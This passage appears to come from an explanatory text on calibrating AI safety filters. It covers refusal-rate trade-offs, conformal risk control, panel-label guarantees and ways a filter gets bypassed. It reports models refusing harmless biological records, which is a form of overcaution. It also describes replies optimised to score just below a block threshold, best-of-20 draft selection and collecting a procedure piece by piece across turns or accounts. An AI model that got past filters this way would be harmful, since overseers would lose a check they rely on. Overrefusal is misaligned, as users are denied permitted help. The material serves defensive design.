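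The cost rule can also help choose between systems. *BioFirewall* (2026) measured how often Claude models refused to engage with records of toxins and with harmless biological records. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 82.8% of the toxins and 37.6% of the harmless records, while Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76.4% and 6.6%. If the two kinds of record are equally common, Sonnet 5's behaviour is preferable only when a miss is at least 4.8 times as bad as a wrongful block. With a hundred harmless records for every toxin, a miss must be about 480 times as bad. The margins of error for the two toxin figures overlap, and if the true rates are equal, Opus 4.8 is better however bad a miss is.

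When harm is rare, false alarms can also far outnumber correct ones. The smaller *HaloGuard 1.0* model wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones, on average over seven benchmarks. If it had the same error rates on a million requests, a thousand of them harmful, it would catch 905 harmful requests and wrongly flag about 43,000 harmless ones, so only about 2% of its alarms would be correct. Ordinary requests are probably easier to classify than benchmark prompts, but a company should measure error rates on its own traffic before choosing a threshold.

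### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, show how to choose a threshold from labelled examples with a proven bound on the average error. The user of the method chooses a loss, which measures how bad an outcome is, and a maximum acceptable average loss, α. The loss must have an upper limit, B, and must never increase when the system becomes more cautious. Given n labelled examples, the method selects the least cautious setting for which

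(total loss on the examples + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

Suppose chemists label 999 replies. The loss is 1 if the filter releases a reply that is a synthesis route, and 0 otherwise, so B is 1. The developer wants α to be 0.01.

| Withhold at a score of | Synthesis routes released | (Routes released + 1) / 1,000 | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 21 | 0.022 | no |
| 0.4 | 14 | 0.015 | no |
| 0.3 | 9 | 0.010 | yes |
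| 0.2 | 4 | 0.005 | yes |

The method sets the threshold at 0.3. Adding B allows for the next reply being the worst kind. The proof assumes that the examples and the next reply are exchangeable, meaning roughly that the next reply was equally likely to turn up anywhere among the examples. The next reply's expected loss then equals the average over all 1,000, which the rule keeps at or below 0.01.

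The bound applies to an average, and individual results can exceed it. Angelopoulos and colleagues aimed to miss no more than 10% of the area of growths in gut images. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average miss rate was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, which implies that many splits exceeded 10%. A filter could also meet a 1% limit overall while missing a fifth of the texts that list steps without quantities.

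The developer also has to choose which replies to average the loss over. If only 1% of all replies are synthesis routes, a filter that releases everything has an average loss of only 0.01 across all replies. Averaging over only the replies labelled as synthesis routes is more useful because it bounds the share of routes that get through, but it requires enough labelled routes. Even if the filter misses none of them, a limit of 1% requires at least 99 examples and a limit of 0.01% requires at least 9,999.

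The original method does not work for the combined loss from both kinds of error, because that loss can rise as the filter becomes more cautious. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the average loss can then come arbitrarily close to its maximum. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) offers a weaker guarantee for such cases, α plus a correction term. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) refines the method by using the fact that B overstates the possible loss at cautious settings. For example, a filter that withholds everything can never release a synthesis route. *CORA* (2026) uses the basic method to limit the expected rate of harmful actions by AI agents that operate a phone.

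### A guarantee about the labels

The proof doesn't require the labels to be correct. If the chemists misread the form, the bound will still hold for the labels they gave. If the labels are majority votes, the bound limits how often the filter releases a text that the majority would call a synthesis route.

One set of answers from the chemists can support several guarantees. For example, a quarter of the panel might say text 4 is a synthesis route, while half say text 5 is and three quarters say text 6 is.

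| Loss when the filter releases a text | Text 4 | Text 5 | Text 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if at least half of the panel call it a synthesis route | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The share of the panel who call it one | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 1 if anyone on the panel calls it one | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three losses satisfy the conditions of the theorem. If a tenth of a model's replies resemble text 4 and the rest resemble texts 0 to 3, a filter that releases everything has an average loss of 0 under the first definition, 0.025 under the second and 0.1 under the third. With α at 0.01, the filter passes only under the first. The developer needs each chemist's separate answer to calculate the other two losses, so a dataset that keeps only majority labels can support only the first guarantee.

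For the filter with a threshold of 0.3, an accurate certificate based on majority votes would read, "For replies from the same source as our 999 examples, there is on average at most a 1% probability that the filter releases a text that at least half of our panel would call a synthesis route." The certificate should include the panel's instructions, because the labels depend on them. It does not establish where the category really begins.

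### Pressure on the line

People and systems often have a reason to get as close to a line as they can. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote in *A Blueprint for Content Governance and Enforcement* (2018) that wherever Facebook drew its line, posts got more engagement as they came closer to it, even from people who said afterwards that they disliked them. Because moving the line would not have helped, Facebook planned to show posts near the line to fewer people.

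Training for helpfulness puts similar pressure on a language model, as in the earlier case of the reply that avoided naming acetic anhydride. If a filter blocks everything with a score of 0.3 or more, training will favour replies that score just below 0.3. Some of these will be harmless texts with slightly more detail, but others will be synthesis routes that the classifier scores too low.

Selecting among drafts has the same effect without any further training. Suppose a filter misses 1% of full procedures, and a system writes 20 drafts of such a procedure and sends the most detailed one that passes. If the filter's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one draft passes is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

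The bound from conformal risk control no longer applies in either case, because the new replies come from a different source than the labelled examples. The developer should label replies from the finished system, after any selection among drafts, and repeat the process whenever the model changes. Relabelling does not help against users who change their questions in response to the filter, since no earlier sample represents what they will try next. Adversarial testing is a better guide to the risk from these users than the bound is.

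Facebook's remedy also has a counterpart in training, a penalty that grows gradually as a reply's score approaches 0.3. This removes the advantage of stopping just below 0.3, but it would also make the model less forthcoming about texts that everyone agrees are harmless.

### Permitted texts that add up

A filter that checks each reply separately can release a synthesis route in pieces. Suppose a student asks about aspirin one detail at a time, and each reply gives only one ingredient, temperature or step. Each reply might fall short of text 4, but together they could contain everything in text 10. A moderator who asks only whether the latest reply adds much to the one before would be following the sorites argument. The moderator should instead compare everything the student has received with the threshold.

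Classifiers that read a whole exchange partly address this. A guarantee could also cover whole conversations. Chemists would label complete conversations, and the loss would be 1 if the released replies together amounted to a synthesis route. Limiting the loss to 1% per reply would not be enough, because replies that are each permissible could still add up to a forbidden conversation.

In live conversations, however, a stricter filter might not always reduce the loss. A student whose question is blocked may rephrase it and get more detail than the first answer would have given. The developer would therefore have to test each threshold in live conversations instead of applying it to old transcripts.

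A filter that checks one conversation at a time cannot detect that somebody is collecting details across several accounts or from several companies' models. One precaution is to withhold the same essential detail everywhere, so that no combination of permitted replies is complete. For aspirin, a model could freely discuss the temperatures and the washing of the crystals if it never identified the second ingredient. This protects only against people who cannot find the missing detail elsewhere, and any school textbook that describes how to make aspirin includes it.
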